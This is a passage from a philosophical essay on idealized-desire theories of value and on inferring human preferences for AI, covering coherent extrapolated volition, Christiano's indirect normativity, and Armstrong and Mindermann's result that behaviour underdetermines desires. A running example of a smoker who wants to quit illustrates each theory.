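In *Dispositional theories of value*, his reprinted symposium paper, Lewis (1999) defines a value as something we would be disposed to value under ideal conditions. For Lewis, to value something is to desire to desire it, and conditions are ideal when we imagine the thing as fully and accurately as possible. "We" means the speaker and people with the same dispositions. Lewis admits that his theory comes "too close for comfort" to implying that different things would have been values if our dispositions had been different.

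Smith's 1989 paper is about moral rightness, but his 1994 book *The Moral Problem* gives a general account of desirability. On this account, it is desirable for the smoker to do whatever her fully rational self would want her to do in her actual circumstances. A fully rational person has no false beliefs and all the relevant true ones, and has made her desires as coherent and unified as she can. Smith thought that all fully rational people would end up with the same desires about what to do in any given situation. If he is wrong, then on his theory nothing is desirable in this sense.

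The four theories can disagree about the same person. Suppose the smoker, with every fact vividly in mind, would still crave a cigarette each evening, wish that she didn't, and want her actual self to avoid the shop.

| Theory | What counts | Result for the smoker |
|---|---|---|
| Brandt | Her own desires after repeated, vivid exposure to the facts | The craving survives, and so does the wish to be rid of it |
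| Railton | What her fully informed self would want her actual self to want | She should want to avoid the shop |
| Lewis | What she would desire to desire, with full imagination | She values not smoking |
| Michael Smith | What any fully rational person would want her to do in her circumstances | She should avoid the shop only if all of them would agree |

Brandt's result does not help the sister, because it leaves the smoker's conflict unresolved. Lewis resolves it by giving priority to second-order desires, which are desires about what to desire. This priority needs a defence, because the wish not to crave cigarettes is itself a desire. As Sobel notes, Smith argued in 1994 that someone who bases reasons on desires has no good ground for preferring a second-order desire to a stronger first-order one.

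### From one person to humanity

Yudkowsky proposed coherent extrapolated volition in 2004 as a goal for a powerful AI. It starts with what each person would want if she knew more, had considered more arguments and understood herself better. It also supposes that people have become more like the people they wish they were, and have matured further in each other's company. The AI would then act where these extrapolated wishes agree and hold back where they conflict. If the smoker and the shop owner would both want a cure for lung cancer after extrapolation, the AI could work on one. If they would still disagree about banning cigarettes, it would not change the law.

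These conditions have different effects. More knowledge might leave the smoker's craving unchanged, but making her more the person she wishes she were would remove it, so this second condition favours the wish to quit before any reflection begins. Yudkowsky also wanted the extrapolation to follow people's extrapolated wishes about how to do it. That seems fair, but it means nobody can write down the procedure without already knowing something about its result.

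The AI researcher Paul Christiano tried to define such a process exactly in *A formalization of indirect normativity* (2012). "Indirect normativity" is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for specifying a goal through a process that would find it, without stating the goal itself. Christiano claimed that, as far as he knew, his was the first precise goal that would not obviously lead to terrible consequences if an AI pursued it without restrictions. He did not think he had solved the problem of controlling AI.

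He first defines a mathematical model of one person. The model determines how she would respond to anything she might see or hear. It includes her memories and bad habits, because they affect her responses, but he doesn't need to label any part of it as a desire.

The second step is to define an imaginary setting in which she has powerful computers and as much time as she needs. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* describes her spending centuries reflecting on the nature of the good. She could study, run experiments, or use the computers to create colleagues to argue with.

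At the end she produces a utility function, U, and the third step is to define the AI's goal as whatever U turns out to be. The definition in Arbital's *Indirect decision theory* has the same form:

U(w) = how good I would judge world w to be after an idealized process of reflection

The AI should then take the action with the highest expected U.

Nobody has to carry out the reflection. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* compares U to the number of primes below 2 to the power of 2¹⁰⁰, which is easy to define but would take far too long to count. We can still estimate it using the prime number theorem, which implies that about one in every 9 × 10²⁹ numbers below that limit is prime. An AI might similarly work out something about U without simulating centuries of thought. Suppose it is deciding whether to remind the smoker of her resolution. It estimates a 0.8 chance that U gives the reminder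 a value of 5 and a 0.2 chance that U gives it −10, because she would resent the nagging. Leaving her alone has a value of 0. The expected value of the reminder is 0.8 × 5 − 0.2 × 10 = 2, so the AI should remind her.

Brain science has a much smaller part here than in the empirical programme. Christiano needs data about a person's brain or behaviour only to specify who is reflecting. That person, rather than a scientist, decides during the reflection which of her brain's valuation systems contains her true desires and which of her choices were mistakes. Ku's program, by contrast, has to find a person's standards for good reasoning in her brain.

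But the model would have to be very accurate. If it was slightly too stubborn or too easily bored, it might reach a different U after several centuries of reflection, even though so small an error might not matter when predicting whether she will buy cigarettes on Tuesday. An AI might also be clever enough to gain a lot of power and still be bad at reasoning about such an abstract definition.

### Comparing whole lives

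Full-information theories require the ideal self to know what her options would be like, which may be impossible. The philosophers David Velleman, Connie Rosati, Don Loeb and David Sobel raised such doubts between 1988 and 1995. In Sobel's example, a person comparing all the first kisses she might have had would need to know what each would feel like to her. But after experiencing several, she could no longer experience another as someone who had never kissed anyone.

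The smoker would have the same trouble comparing two futures. In one, she quits, and ten years later she hardly thinks about cigarettes. In the other, she keeps smoking and enjoys it most evenings. She could not know what both lives are like at the same time, because she would need to have lost the craving to know the first and still have it to know the second.

To compare two lives, a person could perhaps live one, forget it, live the other, and then get both sets of memories back. Sobel considered a version of this in 1994. But the person who remembers both lives isn't the one who lived either of them, and her own temperament affects which memories she finds more appealing. Rosati argued that no neutral point of view is available, because anyone able to compare the lives must already have some character and judge from it.

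One response is to require less of the ideal self. Lewis requires accurate imagination, and the philosopher Bernard Williams required only freedom from false beliefs. The smoker needs only a fair idea of the next few months with and without cigarettes to decide about tonight's packet, not a survey of every possible life. This seems to me the right way to save the theory for ordinary decisions, but someone then has to say how much understanding is enough, and the verdict may depend on their answer.

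Rosati's own solution was a "two-tier" view, on which the ideal conditions must be ones that the actual person would accept as authoritative when she is sober and thinking about the matter. The smoker might trust a version of herself who had been off cigarettes for a year, but might not trust one who remembered living nine thousand lives.

### Why idealize at all?

David Enoch raised a different objection in his 2005 article "Why Idealize?". It makes sense to check your watch's battery because the correct time doesn't depend on your watch. If the correct time were simply whatever your watch showed, a flat battery wouldn't matter. According to theories of idealized reflection, the smoker's attitudes determine what is good for her, so Enoch asked why anyone who accepts such a theory should improve those attitudes first. Doing so seems to assume that there is already a right answer for them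 to track.

Enoch thought it was ad hoc to defend idealizing on the grounds that it gives more plausible results, such as not telling the woman to marry her sweetheart. He also thought that people's ordinary tendency to trust their informed desires more doesn't help the defender, because it comes from a belief, perhaps false, that some things are valuable independently of anyone's desires. He conceded that his argument fails against theories that set out to revise our ordinary ideas about value. This is a large concession because, as Sobel points out, Brandt, Railton, Lewis and Bernard Williams all offered their theories as revisions of this kind.

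Sobel also gives a direct answer, using a test of which ice cream a person likes best. A careful tester would have her clean her palate between flavours and would vary their order, so that traces of toothpaste didn't spoil whichever came first. The tester can do this without any opinion about which flavour should win. The procedure has to get right what each flavour tastes like, but her preference can still be what makes one of them her favourite.

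In Sobel's view, idealization gives a person an accurate forecast, emotional as well as intellectual, of what she would be getting. A desire based on a false picture is, in a sense, a desire for the thing in the picture. A woman may want a happy marriage to a man who doesn't exist in quite the form she imagines. Sobel thinks this is what people mean when they say they didn't "really" want something.

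This reply to Enoch works well for the marriage and the pineapple, but less well for the smoker, who already knows what a cigarette is like. She may need a better forecast of life after quitting, but ignorance is not her main problem on the pavement. Sobel's argument also justifies giving a person accurate information, but not making her desires more coherent or turning her into the person she wishes she were. Much of what Smith and Yudkowsky add would therefore need a separate defence.

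On a rival explanation, information helps by showing people how to get what they already want. In an example of Bernard Williams's, a man wants to drink what is in his glass because he thinks it is gin, but it is petrol. He doesn't need new desires, because he wanted gin all along and was only wrong about how to get it. Donald Hubin argued in 1996 that we can rely on what a person already wants for its own sake, and use information only to find the means. On this view, if the woman's marriage disappoints her, that is a sign that she never wanted it for its own sake. Sobel replies that Enoch can't use this idea, because Enoch thinks Hubin also owes an explanation of why some desires count and others don't. That is a fair reply to Enoch, but someone who accepts Hubin's view can leave out hypothetical selves and go back to looking for the desires a person actually has.

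Enoch's last argument was that only actual desires keep a person's good connected to her as she is. Sobel answers that people often feel more distant from their actual desires than from their informed ones. The smoker, for example, may well feel that her craving is foreign to her and that her informed wish to be rid of it is her own. People also don't feel threatened when information changes their desires in ordinary cases, such as when visitors to a town ask the locals where to eat and the advice changes what they want for dinner.

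### Choosing the procedure

Even if idealizing is justified, someone has to choose how to do it. Choosing full information as the standard may not be neutral because, as Velleman objected, the same fact can be presented in many ways, with different effects on what a person wants. A table of death rates and a photograph of a lung may convey the same risk, and neither is the only vivid way to present it.

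The order of experiences may matter too. Suppose the smoker starts out neutral about another year of smoking, valuing it at 0. A day on a hospital ward would lower this value by 4, and a summer evening outside with her smoking friends would raise it by 4. Like most people, she resists experiences that go against her current view, so they have only half their usual effect. If she visits the ward first, the value falls to −4 and then rises to −2. If she sees her friends first, it rises to 4 and then falls to 2. The same two experiences therefore lead her to opposite verdicts, depending on which comes first.

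If we called her resistance a bias and removed it, she would end at 0 either way in this example and have no verdict. It also isn't clear what makes it a bias. We could check her estimate of a building's height against the building, but here her final attitude is supposed to *make* the answer correct, so there is nothing to check it against.

The smoker's mood when she reflects raises the same difficulty. On a calm Sunday she may forget how strong the craving gets and underestimate what she would give up by quitting, but at six in the evening she may think of little except the craving. Most theorists prefer the calm Sunday, and they may be right, but the facts about cigarettes don't establish that.

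In Christiano's setting she would have centuries to reflect. After three hundred years, most of them without cigarettes, she might have forgotten how the first week of quitting felt and find it obvious that her old self should quit. Or thirty years of coughing might seem short to her by then, and she might tell her old self to keep smoking and enjoy the evenings. The centuries would give her far more experience than the woman on the pavement, but would also leave the two with much less in common.

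The smoker's own standards could determine how she should reflect, but they may conflict, as they can in Ku's program. This approach would also make it impossible for her to be wrong about how to reflect. For example, if she likes to settle questions about smoking by reading only what tobacco companies publish, that material would help determine what she really wants.

It would be circular to reply that she would not choose that method if she had thought about it properly, because "properly" is the word we were trying to define. Requiring that a procedure lead to a self who approves of it would rule out very little. A cult member may approve of the process that turned him into one. The smoker who visited the ward first may be glad she did, because it kept her from being taken in by a pleasant evening, but if she had gone out first, she might be equally glad that she hadn't let a frightening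 day spoil her judgement.

Ideal reflection also has no obvious stopping point. If a century of thought is better than a weekend, a thousand years might be better still, and even after a thousand years the person might have made a mistake that ten colleagues would have caught. A practical process can stop when money or time runs out, but those limits can't justify a stopping point when the result *constitutes* what the person wants.

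Defenders can hope that all the reasonable procedures lead to roughly the same place, so that these choices don't matter. Experiments can partly test whether people's views do converge. Defenders can also accept some vagueness, as we do with the word "bald". Even if her possible reflective selves disagree about the evening packet, presumably none of them wants her to smoke sixty a day, so smoking that much would be a mistake on any version of the theory. This reply works for clear cases, but it does not help with the bank card if half of her reflective selves would want her sister to hand it back.

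The smoker can bet on convergence without losing anything only if she has no firm views yet, because then, without convergence, every verdict is as good as any other. If she is already certain that she wants to quit, and has organized her life around it, she could lose something she cares about now by deferring to a procedure that might have gone either way.

### When reflection goes wrong

A person who thought alone for centuries might go mad, a group might bully its members into agreement, or someone might come across an idea that takes over everyone who hears it, whatever its merits. We can describe these failures in advance, and if one happened inside Christiano's process, we would not accept the resulting U as what the smoker really wanted. But if we can say that the process has failed, we must have some other idea of what she wants, so what she wants can't be defined as the output of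 the process.

The obvious reply is that the people inside the process can foresee any danger that we can, and they will have far more time to deal with it. For example, they can quarantine some of their group, expose them to a new idea, and watch what happens before anyone else hears it.

That is reassuring only if they notice the danger in time. They may not think of it until it has already changed them, and by then they may not regard it as a danger. Including many different people would make it more likely that somebody notices, but would also create more social pressure. We at least know what pressures we are under now, and we share our present values. We can't be sure that we would know the pressures on people who have been reflecting for four hundred years, or share their values.

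The reply may be good enough for Christiano's purposes. He wanted a goal that an AI could pursue without obvious disaster, and a process that would probably catch its own mistakes might provide one. The reply works less well as an account of what "really wants" means. If the process failed and nobody inside it noticed, the definition would still count the result as what the person really wants.

### Being told what you would want

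Suppose all these problems were solved, and the smoker's ideal self has every fact and all the time she needs to decide whether to advise quitting. According to the theory, the right answer is whatever she would decide under ideal conditions. But she is already in those conditions, so trying to work out what she would decide leads her back to the same question, and she has to decide without the theory's help.

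Theories that rely on desire may avoid the circle, because a desire can arise without anyone choosing it. A smoker's ideal self might simply find that she wants the smoker to quit. But if the ideal self's desires conflict, she may have to choose between them, and then she is deciding what she wants rather than discovering it.

The actual smoker could do the same on the way home. If she learned for certain that after long reflection she would choose to go on smoking, this might be good evidence that she had overlooked something, and she would be wise to find out what. But she might look into it, still want to quit, and tell her sister to keep the card.

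## Whether behaviour and brain data can single out one set of desires

Someone who distrusts idealized reflection could instead collect more of the smoker's receipts and brain scans, but this would settle what she wants only if enough data eventually pointed to one set of desires. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann argue that behaviour never does, even for an observer who knows everything a person would do and prefers simple explanations. They prove part of this claim and only argue for the rest.

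### Planners and rewards

Armstrong and Mindermann describe a person by her reward function R, which takes values between −1 and 1, and her planner p, which turns a reward function into a policy. The planner contains all her good sense and biases. A decomposition of her policy π is any pair (p, R) for which p(R) = π.

They also give the observer her entire policy, so he can't learn anything more by watching her for longer. The policies in their proof are deterministic, but a state can include the date and everything that has happened so far, so one policy can produce eight purchases and two refusals.

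Researchers already knew of two milder ambiguities. Adding a constant to every reward, or doubling them all, doesn't change which actions are best, but this is harmless because the ranking stays the same. Her behaviour in one setting may also fit several different reward functions, and the observer can deal with that by watching her in other settings. But this works only if she always does what is best by her own lights. Without that assumption, the problem is much worse:

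For every policy π and every reward function R, there is a planner p such that p(R) = π.

The proof takes one line. Let p be the planner that produces π no matter which reward function goes into it.

The smallest example has one state, the shop counter at six o'clock, and two actions. Suppose the smoker always buys. All four of these decompositions fit:

| Planner | Reward for buying | Reward for walking past | What she is after |
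|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores rewards and always buys | 0 | 0 | Nothing |
| Picks the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 | 0 | Buying |
| Picks the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 | 0 | Not buying |
| Wants to quit but gives in to cravings | −0.5 | 0.5 | Quitting |

Armstrong and Mindermann call the first three degenerate, and the same recipes work for any policy. The second looks like common sense here, but applied to her whole life it gives her a point for everything she does, including missing her bus and misspelling her own street, which implies that she never makes a mistake. The third recipe implies that everything she does is a mistake.

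Choosing the wrong decomposition can do harm, which Armstrong and Mindermann measure by *regret*, the best reward available minus the reward received. They use a theorem from Tom Everitt and colleagues: if any reward function is possible, then whatever a helper does, some reward function makes the regret at least half as large as the worst regret possible. The smoker's sister, for example, can keep the bank card or hand it back. For all she knows, either choice could be worth 1 to the smoker and the other −1. If she keeps the card, the regret could be 2, the maximum. If she tosses a coin to decide, the expected reward is 0 when it could have been 1, so the regret is 1 whichever choice is better, and no other plan can guarantee a smaller regret.

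### Why simplicity doesn't help

There are always strange theories that fit the data, and scientists usually set them aside because simpler ones fit equally well. Armstrong and Mindermann's main contribution is to explain why preferring simpler theories may not work for inferring desires.

They measure complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that outputs something. A short piece of code can apply p to R and get π, so the policy is at most slightly more complex than its simplest decomposition. But short pieces of code can also turn π into each of the degenerate pairs. For the first pair, the code wraps π in a planner that ignores its input and adds a reward function that is always 0. For the second, it writes a reward function that checks whether an action is the one π would choose, and adds a planner that picks the action with the highest reward. The code for the third is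 the same as for the second, with two minus signs added.

Suppose the simplest decomposition of the smoker's policy takes 1,000,000 bits, and these conversions never add more than 1,000 bits. Each degenerate pair then takes at most 1,001,000 bits.

It is also hard to use simplicity to tell a person's desires from their exact opposite. Let (p, R) be the decomposition we would consider correct, and let −p be the planner that reverses the sign of any reward function and then does what p would do. Then −p applied to −R gives the same policy as p applied to R, and describing it takes only two more minus signs. For example, a woman who wants to quit smoking, plans fairly well and sometimes gives in behaves exactly like a woman with the opposite desires whose planning is disastrous except on the evenings when she buys a packet.

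The proofs of these results assume that the programming language can express the conversions briefly. This assumption matters because complexity depends on the language. Someone could invent a language in which the program for the correct decomposition is "0" and every other program is very long, but they would have to know the correct decomposition first.

The proofs show that some wrong answers are *nearly* as simple as the simplest answer. The correct decomposition could still be the simplest, in which case a strict preference for short programs would select it. A simplicity prior typically halves a theory's probability for each extra bit, so even a ten-bit advantage would make a theory about 1,000 times more probable than its rival. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore need a further claim, that any reasonable decomposition is much more complex than the degenerate ones. They conjecture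 this and argue for it informally.

One of their arguments is that a reasonable decomposition has to contain the exact size of every bias. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of a person's biases would have to include how strong this effect is in her for each kind of product, which the degenerate pairs don't include.

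They also point out that people disagree about what is rational. In a 1984 study, Americans and Indians gave systematically different explanations of the same behaviour. In another study, people disagreed about the right answer to the Allais paradox, a puzzle about gambles, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. Choosing one decomposition therefore requires information about whoever is judging as well as about the person being judged. Finally, they argue that people have looked for a simple method for thousands of years and not found one.

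These arguments are suggestive, but a complicated decomposition can still be the shortest description of a complicated person. Her biases affect what she does, so any program for her policy has to produce them. The answer depends on how many extra bits it takes to mark them as biases, which the informal arguments don't establish. One reviewer of an earlier draft of *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* called the complexity assumption unjustified, then found Armstrong and Mindermann's reply convincing. The long search for a method is weak evidence, since physicists are still searching for the basic laws too, and few have given up on simplicity as a guide.

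The problem of reversed desires doesn't depend on the conjecture. If the correct decomposition is shorter than its opposite by only the few bits needed to write two minus signs, the opposite could be shorter in a different programming language. It would be strange if the choice of language determined whether the smoker wants to quit.

In *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, Armstrong imagines a rival to general relativity in which invisible angels push every particle exactly where Einstein's equations predict. No observation could favour either theory, but a physicist could accept the tie, because someone who believed in the angels would still make all the right predictions. The choice matters more with desires, because two accounts of what a person wants can predict the same behaviour but imply different ways to help that person. A reader of the post gave the example of an AI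 that sees a man drink coffee and never try heroin. The AI could conclude that drinking coffee is a mistake and he would rather do without it, or that avoiding heroin is the mistake, because if he tried it he would be happy and act as if he wanted more.

### The receipts again, with a craving

An economist may feel entitled to ignore decompositions as silly as the degenerate ones. But the same ambiguity affects sensible explanations. The noisy-choice rule, by which better options are more likely but not certain, earlier turned the smoker's eight purchases in ten evenings into a preference for smoking. Now suppose that a craving b also pushes her towards buying, without making the cigarettes worth any more to her:

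P(buy) / P(walk past) = exp(β × [Q(buy) − Q(walk past)] + b)

She still buys on 80% of evenings, so the ratio is still 4. If β is 1 and b is 2, taking logarithms gives:

Q(buy) − Q(walk past) = ln 4 − 2 ≈ 1.39 − 2 = −0.61

The same receipts now imply that she prefers not to smoke. With a craving of 2, they favour the quitting hypothesis by about 4.7 to 1, whereas without the craving they favoured the smoking hypothesis by 4,096 to 1. A strong craving would make her buy most evenings whatever she preferred, so each purchase is weak evidence. But the two evenings when she walked past without buying would be very surprising if she both preferred smoking and had the craving.

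When β is 1, the receipts determine only the sum of the craving and the difference in value. She prefers to smoke if the craving is below 1.39 and to quit if it is above that.

The observer could also watch her at home on a quiet morning, when she could order cigarettes online but doesn't. If she has no craving at home, this suggests she would rather not smoke. But another observer could say that at home she forgets how much she enjoys smoking and worries about her sister's disapproval. He would trust her behaviour at the shop and treat the quiet morning as biased. The theorem guarantees that some story like this will fit no matter how many situations they watch, but the story may not be plausible. An observer who relies on plausibility is using something besides the observations.

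### Perfect prediction

Christiano (2015), in *The easy goal inference problem is still hard*, explains why a better model of the smoker wouldn't be enough for these observers. He imagines that we have unlimited computing power and a table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations. The "easy" problem is to use the table to find any reasonable approximation to what that person wants. He calls it easy because it assumes a table nobody will ever have, but he thinks researchers have made very little progress on it.

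Machine learning usually aims to make models more accurate. A perfectly accurate model of the smoker would predict that she buys eight packets in ten evenings, and an AI that copied the model would buy eight too. To help her do better, the AI would need a way to tell which parts of her behaviour to keep and which to throw out. Christiano therefore thinks the model of her mistakes is "the main affair". Accuracy doesn't help to choose that model, because every decomposition of the table is equally accurate.

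Christiano accepts that the problem is manageable in narrow domains. If someone is driving across town, we can assume that she wants to arrive and that her wrong turns are errors. We probably couldn't make such simple assumptions about someone designing a city or running a company. Progress in cognitive science might provide an answer, but he thinks it is more likely to show that the question "wasn't well defined". His best guess is that if the brain is optimizing any one thing, it is reproductive success, which is not the kind of answer people want.

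Centaur is a real model that partly approximates Christiano's table. Marcel Binz and colleagues, who described it in *Nature* in 2025, built it by training an existing language model on more than 10 million choices by about 60,000 people in 160 psychology experiments. It predicted the choices of people left out of the training data better than most of the specialized models that psychologists had built for particular experiments. It did this without labelling anything as a desire or a mistake. A version trained on the smoker's evenings might be very useful to the shopkeeper, but it would not show her sister what to do with the card.

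Critics, including the psychologist Jeffrey Bowers, doubt that Centaur is a good model of the mind. They object that it can match people's choices without working the way people do, and that it can recall strings of digits far longer than anyone could remember. This gives reason to doubt its predictions in situations unlike the experiments. But Christiano's problem would remain even if Centaur predicted people's choices correctly in every situation.

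### Looking inside

Two people can behave in the same way for different reasons. Armstrong and Mindermann give an example in which looking inside the brain helps tell such reasons apart. Alice is playing poker against Bob. With the cards on the table she has a full house, and she can lose only if Bob holds both of the remaining tens. That is unlikely, but Bob has been playing very confidently. Alice calls his bet.

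A poker player who calls Bob's bet may want the money and expect to win because of her cards. Or she may want to seduce Bob by letting him win, and expect to lose because he seems confident. The two reward functions are exact opposites, and her call fits both. If we could read the program she runs, we could tell which one she has. She wants the money if the program estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls when that chance is above a half, and she wants to seduce Bob if it estimates the chance from his behaviour and calls when it is below a half.

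This works only if the part of the program labelled "chance of winning" really represents her chance of winning. The brain has no labels like those a programmer might write.

Armstrong's *Learning human preferences* distinguishes three kinds of access to a person. With *black-box* access, we know what she would do in any situation. With *white-box* access, we also know the mechanism that produces her behaviour. With *structured white-box* access, we also know which part of the mechanism to label "beliefs", which "preferences" and which "action selector". A perfect brain scan would give only white-box access.

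Armstrong thinks simplicity is very effective for inferring a mechanism from behaviour, but not for labelling the mechanism's parts. Someone could swap the labels "beliefs" and "preferences" without changing any connections between the parts. They could also shrink both parts to wires and count the rest of the brain as the action selector. This labelling is nearly the same as the planner that ignores rewards, and it is simpler than a sensible one because nobody has to specify where one part ends and the next begins.

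Armstrong's *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever…* also gives an example in which we know the whole mechanism and still can't tell what the agent wants. The agent presses one button repeatedly. If an outsider presses a switch, the agent starts pressing a second button instead, and another press of the switch sends it back to the first. It does nothing else until it shuts off. The agent may want to press the first button, in which case the switch works like coercive brain surgery. It may want to press the second, in which case the switch frees it from some annoying social obligation. Or the switch may change which button it enjoys pressing.

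The smoker's first year of cigarettes may have worked like the switch. Perhaps nicotine overrode what she wanted, helped her stop doing what her parents wanted, or just changed her tastes. But her brain contains far more than the agent with the buttons does, including memories, plans and opinions about her own smoking. These give the observer much more evidence, but he still has to decide what it shows about what she wants.

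Armstrong proposes adding *structural assumptions* about what the labels mean. For example, preferences usually change more slowly than beliefs, and sudden changes in preferences tend to come with personal crises. With enough of these assumptions, perhaps only something that is clearly a preference will fit the label. Armstrong doesn't know how many we would need. In his optimistic scenario, a few are enough for an algorithm to sort the brain into plausible parts, but in his pessimistic one, preferences, beliefs and biases are so tangled that even a great many examples don't separate them.

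One reader wondered whether preferences are part of the mechanism or something that onlookers calculate from many parts of it, in which case there would be no module to label. Another thought that the right labels would be simple because they are so useful. For example, when two hockey teams change ends between periods, it is much easier to describe what happens next if you know that each team wants to score. Armstrong replied that such labels may seem simple to us only because we already have an intuitive understanding of minds.

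### What the parts do

Neuroscientists could object that they already have good reasons for their labels. If a state drives learning, attracts an animal towards things and guides its plans, it functions as a reward or a value, and they can test whether a state does these things.

This reply works well against the degenerate decompositions. The first implies that nothing is rewarding to the smoker, but the brain's dopamine signals do respond to rewards, so it fits her behaviour but not her brain. The second requires a state that registers "this is what I do" and determines every action, and there is no sign of one. The second and third also imply that she considers only the next action, but people can plan several steps ahead.

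Exactly opposite desires are harder to exclude. If a signal strengthens whatever action came just before it, someone could still call the signal a punishment and say that the brain learns to seek punishment. No experiment would prove them wrong, because they don't dispute what the signal does. But if "reward" means a signal that strengthens the actions before it, they are only misusing the word "punishment".

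Armstrong and Mindermann would count this definition of reward as a normative assumption, a very broad term they use for any belief about which rewards are likely, or about what is roughly rational, that doesn't come from observation. Biologists also go beyond listing what hearts do when they say that the heart's job is to pump blood and not to make a thumping noise, but we don't usually think of that as a value judgement. Defining reward as whatever drives learning seems to be the same kind of assumption, and it doesn't favour any particular way of living.

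The claim that the smoker *really* wants whatever drives her learning is a separate one. Nicotine strongly drives learning and attracts her to the shop, so by those tests her craving belongs in Q, the value of buying, not in b, the bias. Her plans after Sunday's resolution, though, may count against buying. Knowing what each part does isn't enough to decide which part to treat as the mistake.

A reader of Armstrong's example with the buttons suggested identifying mistakes by their effect on evolutionary fitness, which might seem a neutral standard. If pressing the switch reduces the agent's fitness, the reader argued, then the switch has damaged the agent, and what it did before is a better guide to what it wants. This test might give a plausible answer about smoking. But Armstrong and Mindermann reject the assumption that people's goals roughly match what increases their evolutionary fitness.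 Couples who use contraception, for example, presumably have other goals.

The appeal to what the parts do can therefore exclude the absurd decompositions, but it doesn't show whether a smoker prefers to smoke or has a strong craving and prefers to quit. I think the theorem is more worrying in cases like the smoker's.

### How many assumptions are enough?

People judge each other's desires all the time, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions that go beyond observation and simplicity. The principle of charity may be one of them. If a few such assumptions are enough to infer desires, the theorem is less of an obstacle than it looks.

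One of Armstrong's readers thought that natural assumptions would rule out most of the candidate reward functions. That morning he had picked up a knife and made a sandwich when he could have stabbed himself. If we assume that he doesn't perversely act against his own desires, this one choice excludes the reward functions on which he wanted to be stabbed. More tests of this kind would exclude many more. He complained that Armstrong had shown one assumption, simplicity, to be insufficient and had then treated the whole problem as very hard.

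Armstrong replied that it is easy to exclude any particular reward function, but many wrong ones remain that are simpler than the right one. By the time we have added enough examples to exclude them all, we may have written the right one ourselves. Neither of them proved how many examples that would take. Armstrong added that he wanted to find the assumptions that would make inverse reinforcement learning work, not to abandon it.

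Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tested a few assumptions on simulated agents. The agents moved around small grids where seven squares carried rewards or penalties. Some planned perfectly, while others gave too much weight to the near future, planned only a few steps ahead, or misjudged the risk of slipping. A neural network had to learn both how the agents planned and which rewards they sought. Shah and colleagues then worked out the best route for each inferred reward function and measured how much of the agent's true reward that route would earn.

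The researchers assumed throughout that an agent plans in the same way in similar environments. With only this assumption and the network's built-in bias towards simple functions, acting on the inferred rewards earned an average of 2.6% of the maximum reward. When they first trained the network to imitate a perfect planner, which built in the assumption that the agents were close to rational, the average rose to 86.4%.

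The version that was so bad at finding rewards was the best at predicting what the agents would do in new grids. Its predictions were right about 62% to 73% of the time, depending on the agent, against 56% to 64% for the version that started from rationality. Anyone who picked the more accurate predictor of the two would have picked the one that had learned almost nothing about what the agents wanted. This is a small-scale example of Christiano's point, with the advantage that the true rewards are known.

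Shah and colleagues also gave the network the true rewards for some tasks. It could learn the agents' biases from these tasks and use them to infer rewards in the others. Acting on the inferred rewards earned 89.5% of the maximum on average. In an interview with Filan, a fellow AI researcher, Shah acknowledged that this setup isn't realistic for people. Filan said experimenters can come closer by paying people in lottery tickets, since two tickets give twice the chance of winning and so should be worth twice as much. But that holds only if people value gambles by their expected utility, which is another assumption about how they plan.

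In the same interview, Shah compared his reliance on simple planners to the problem of induction. We can't prove that some hidden god won't turn off the sun tomorrow, but we have to ignore such possibilities to learn anything. This is a fair defence of the assumption that an agent plans in similar ways in similar places. It doesn't justify the assumption that the agent is close to rational, which made most of the difference. That assumption was mostly true of the simulated agents because Shah and colleagues built them that way, but it may be false of the smoker at six o'clock.

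Even good assumptions about people will be slightly wrong. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, proved that in the worst case a tiny error in the model of a person can produce an enormous error in the inferred reward. But their proof relies on a hypothetical person whose behaviour departs from the model at exactly the actions the observer happens to see.

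They then proved a more encouraging result for people whose behaviour changes smoothly with their rewards. Roughly, if someone already prefers chocolate to vanilla, making chocolate more rewarding should never make her switch to vanilla. For such people:

expected squared error in the reward ≤ (2/c) × gap between the model and the person

Here c measures how sharply the person's behaviour depends on her rewards, and the gap measures how much her choices differ on average from the model's predictions. If c is 0.5 and the gap is 0.01, the expected squared error is at most 0.04, or a typical error of about 0.2.

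Hong and colleagues also used recordings of ten people steering a spacecraft to a landing pad in a simple video game. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash too early. The more accurately the model described their steering, the better it inferred where they were trying to land.

The smoker's case is similar when β is 1. If the observer leaves out a craving of 0.2, his estimate of the difference in value is off by 0.2, but he still concludes correctly that she prefers to smoke. If he leaves out a craving of 2, he gets her preference backwards. So it is worth improving a model that is roughly right. But Hong and colleagues assume that there is one true reward function to identify, whereas the smoker's observers also disagree about whether the craving is an error in the model or part of what she wants.

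Another approach is to change what counts as a good explanation. One of Armstrong's readers suggested that the reward function should be simple and that the person should be *effective* at pursuing it. The mathematician Vanessa Kosoy has proposed a more formal method along these lines for inferring a utility function from an agent's program. In outline, a utility function U gets a higher score if it is simple and if few random programs would do as well by it as the agent does:

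score(U) = log₂(1 / share of random programs that do at least as well by U) − complexity of U in bits

Shorter programs count for more in the share. If U takes 100 bits to describe, and only one random program in 2³⁰⁰ would satisfy U as well as the agent does, then U's score is 300 − 100 = 200.

The degenerate explanations score badly on this measure. If U is always zero, every program does equally well, so U scores about 0. If U rewards the agent for doing exactly what it does, only programs that behave the same way do as well. For an agent that takes a million bits to describe, this adds about a million points, but describing U also takes about a million bits, which are subtracted, so the score is again about 0. If U is the opposite of what the agent pursues, almost every random program does better than the agent, which leaves a score of about −100.

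This is an advance on simplicity alone. By assuming that agents are good at getting what they want, it excludes all the degenerate explanations, and exactly opposite desires too, without anyone having to label the parts of a brain. However, the reader who made the simpler suggestion noticed that such a method tends to pick out simple things that are useful for many purposes. For example, it might identify money as something the smoker wants for its own sake, because she is good at earning it.

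The assumption also makes it harder to recognise the desires of anyone who keeps failing at something she cares about. Almost no random program would ever produce a trip to a shop to buy cigarettes, so nearly all of them would do better than the smoker at not smoking. The wish to quit would therefore score very poorly if it were judged only on her evenings. Her whole life would include better evidence, such as the Sunday when she gave her sister the card.

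## What experiments have found about wanting and believing in the brain

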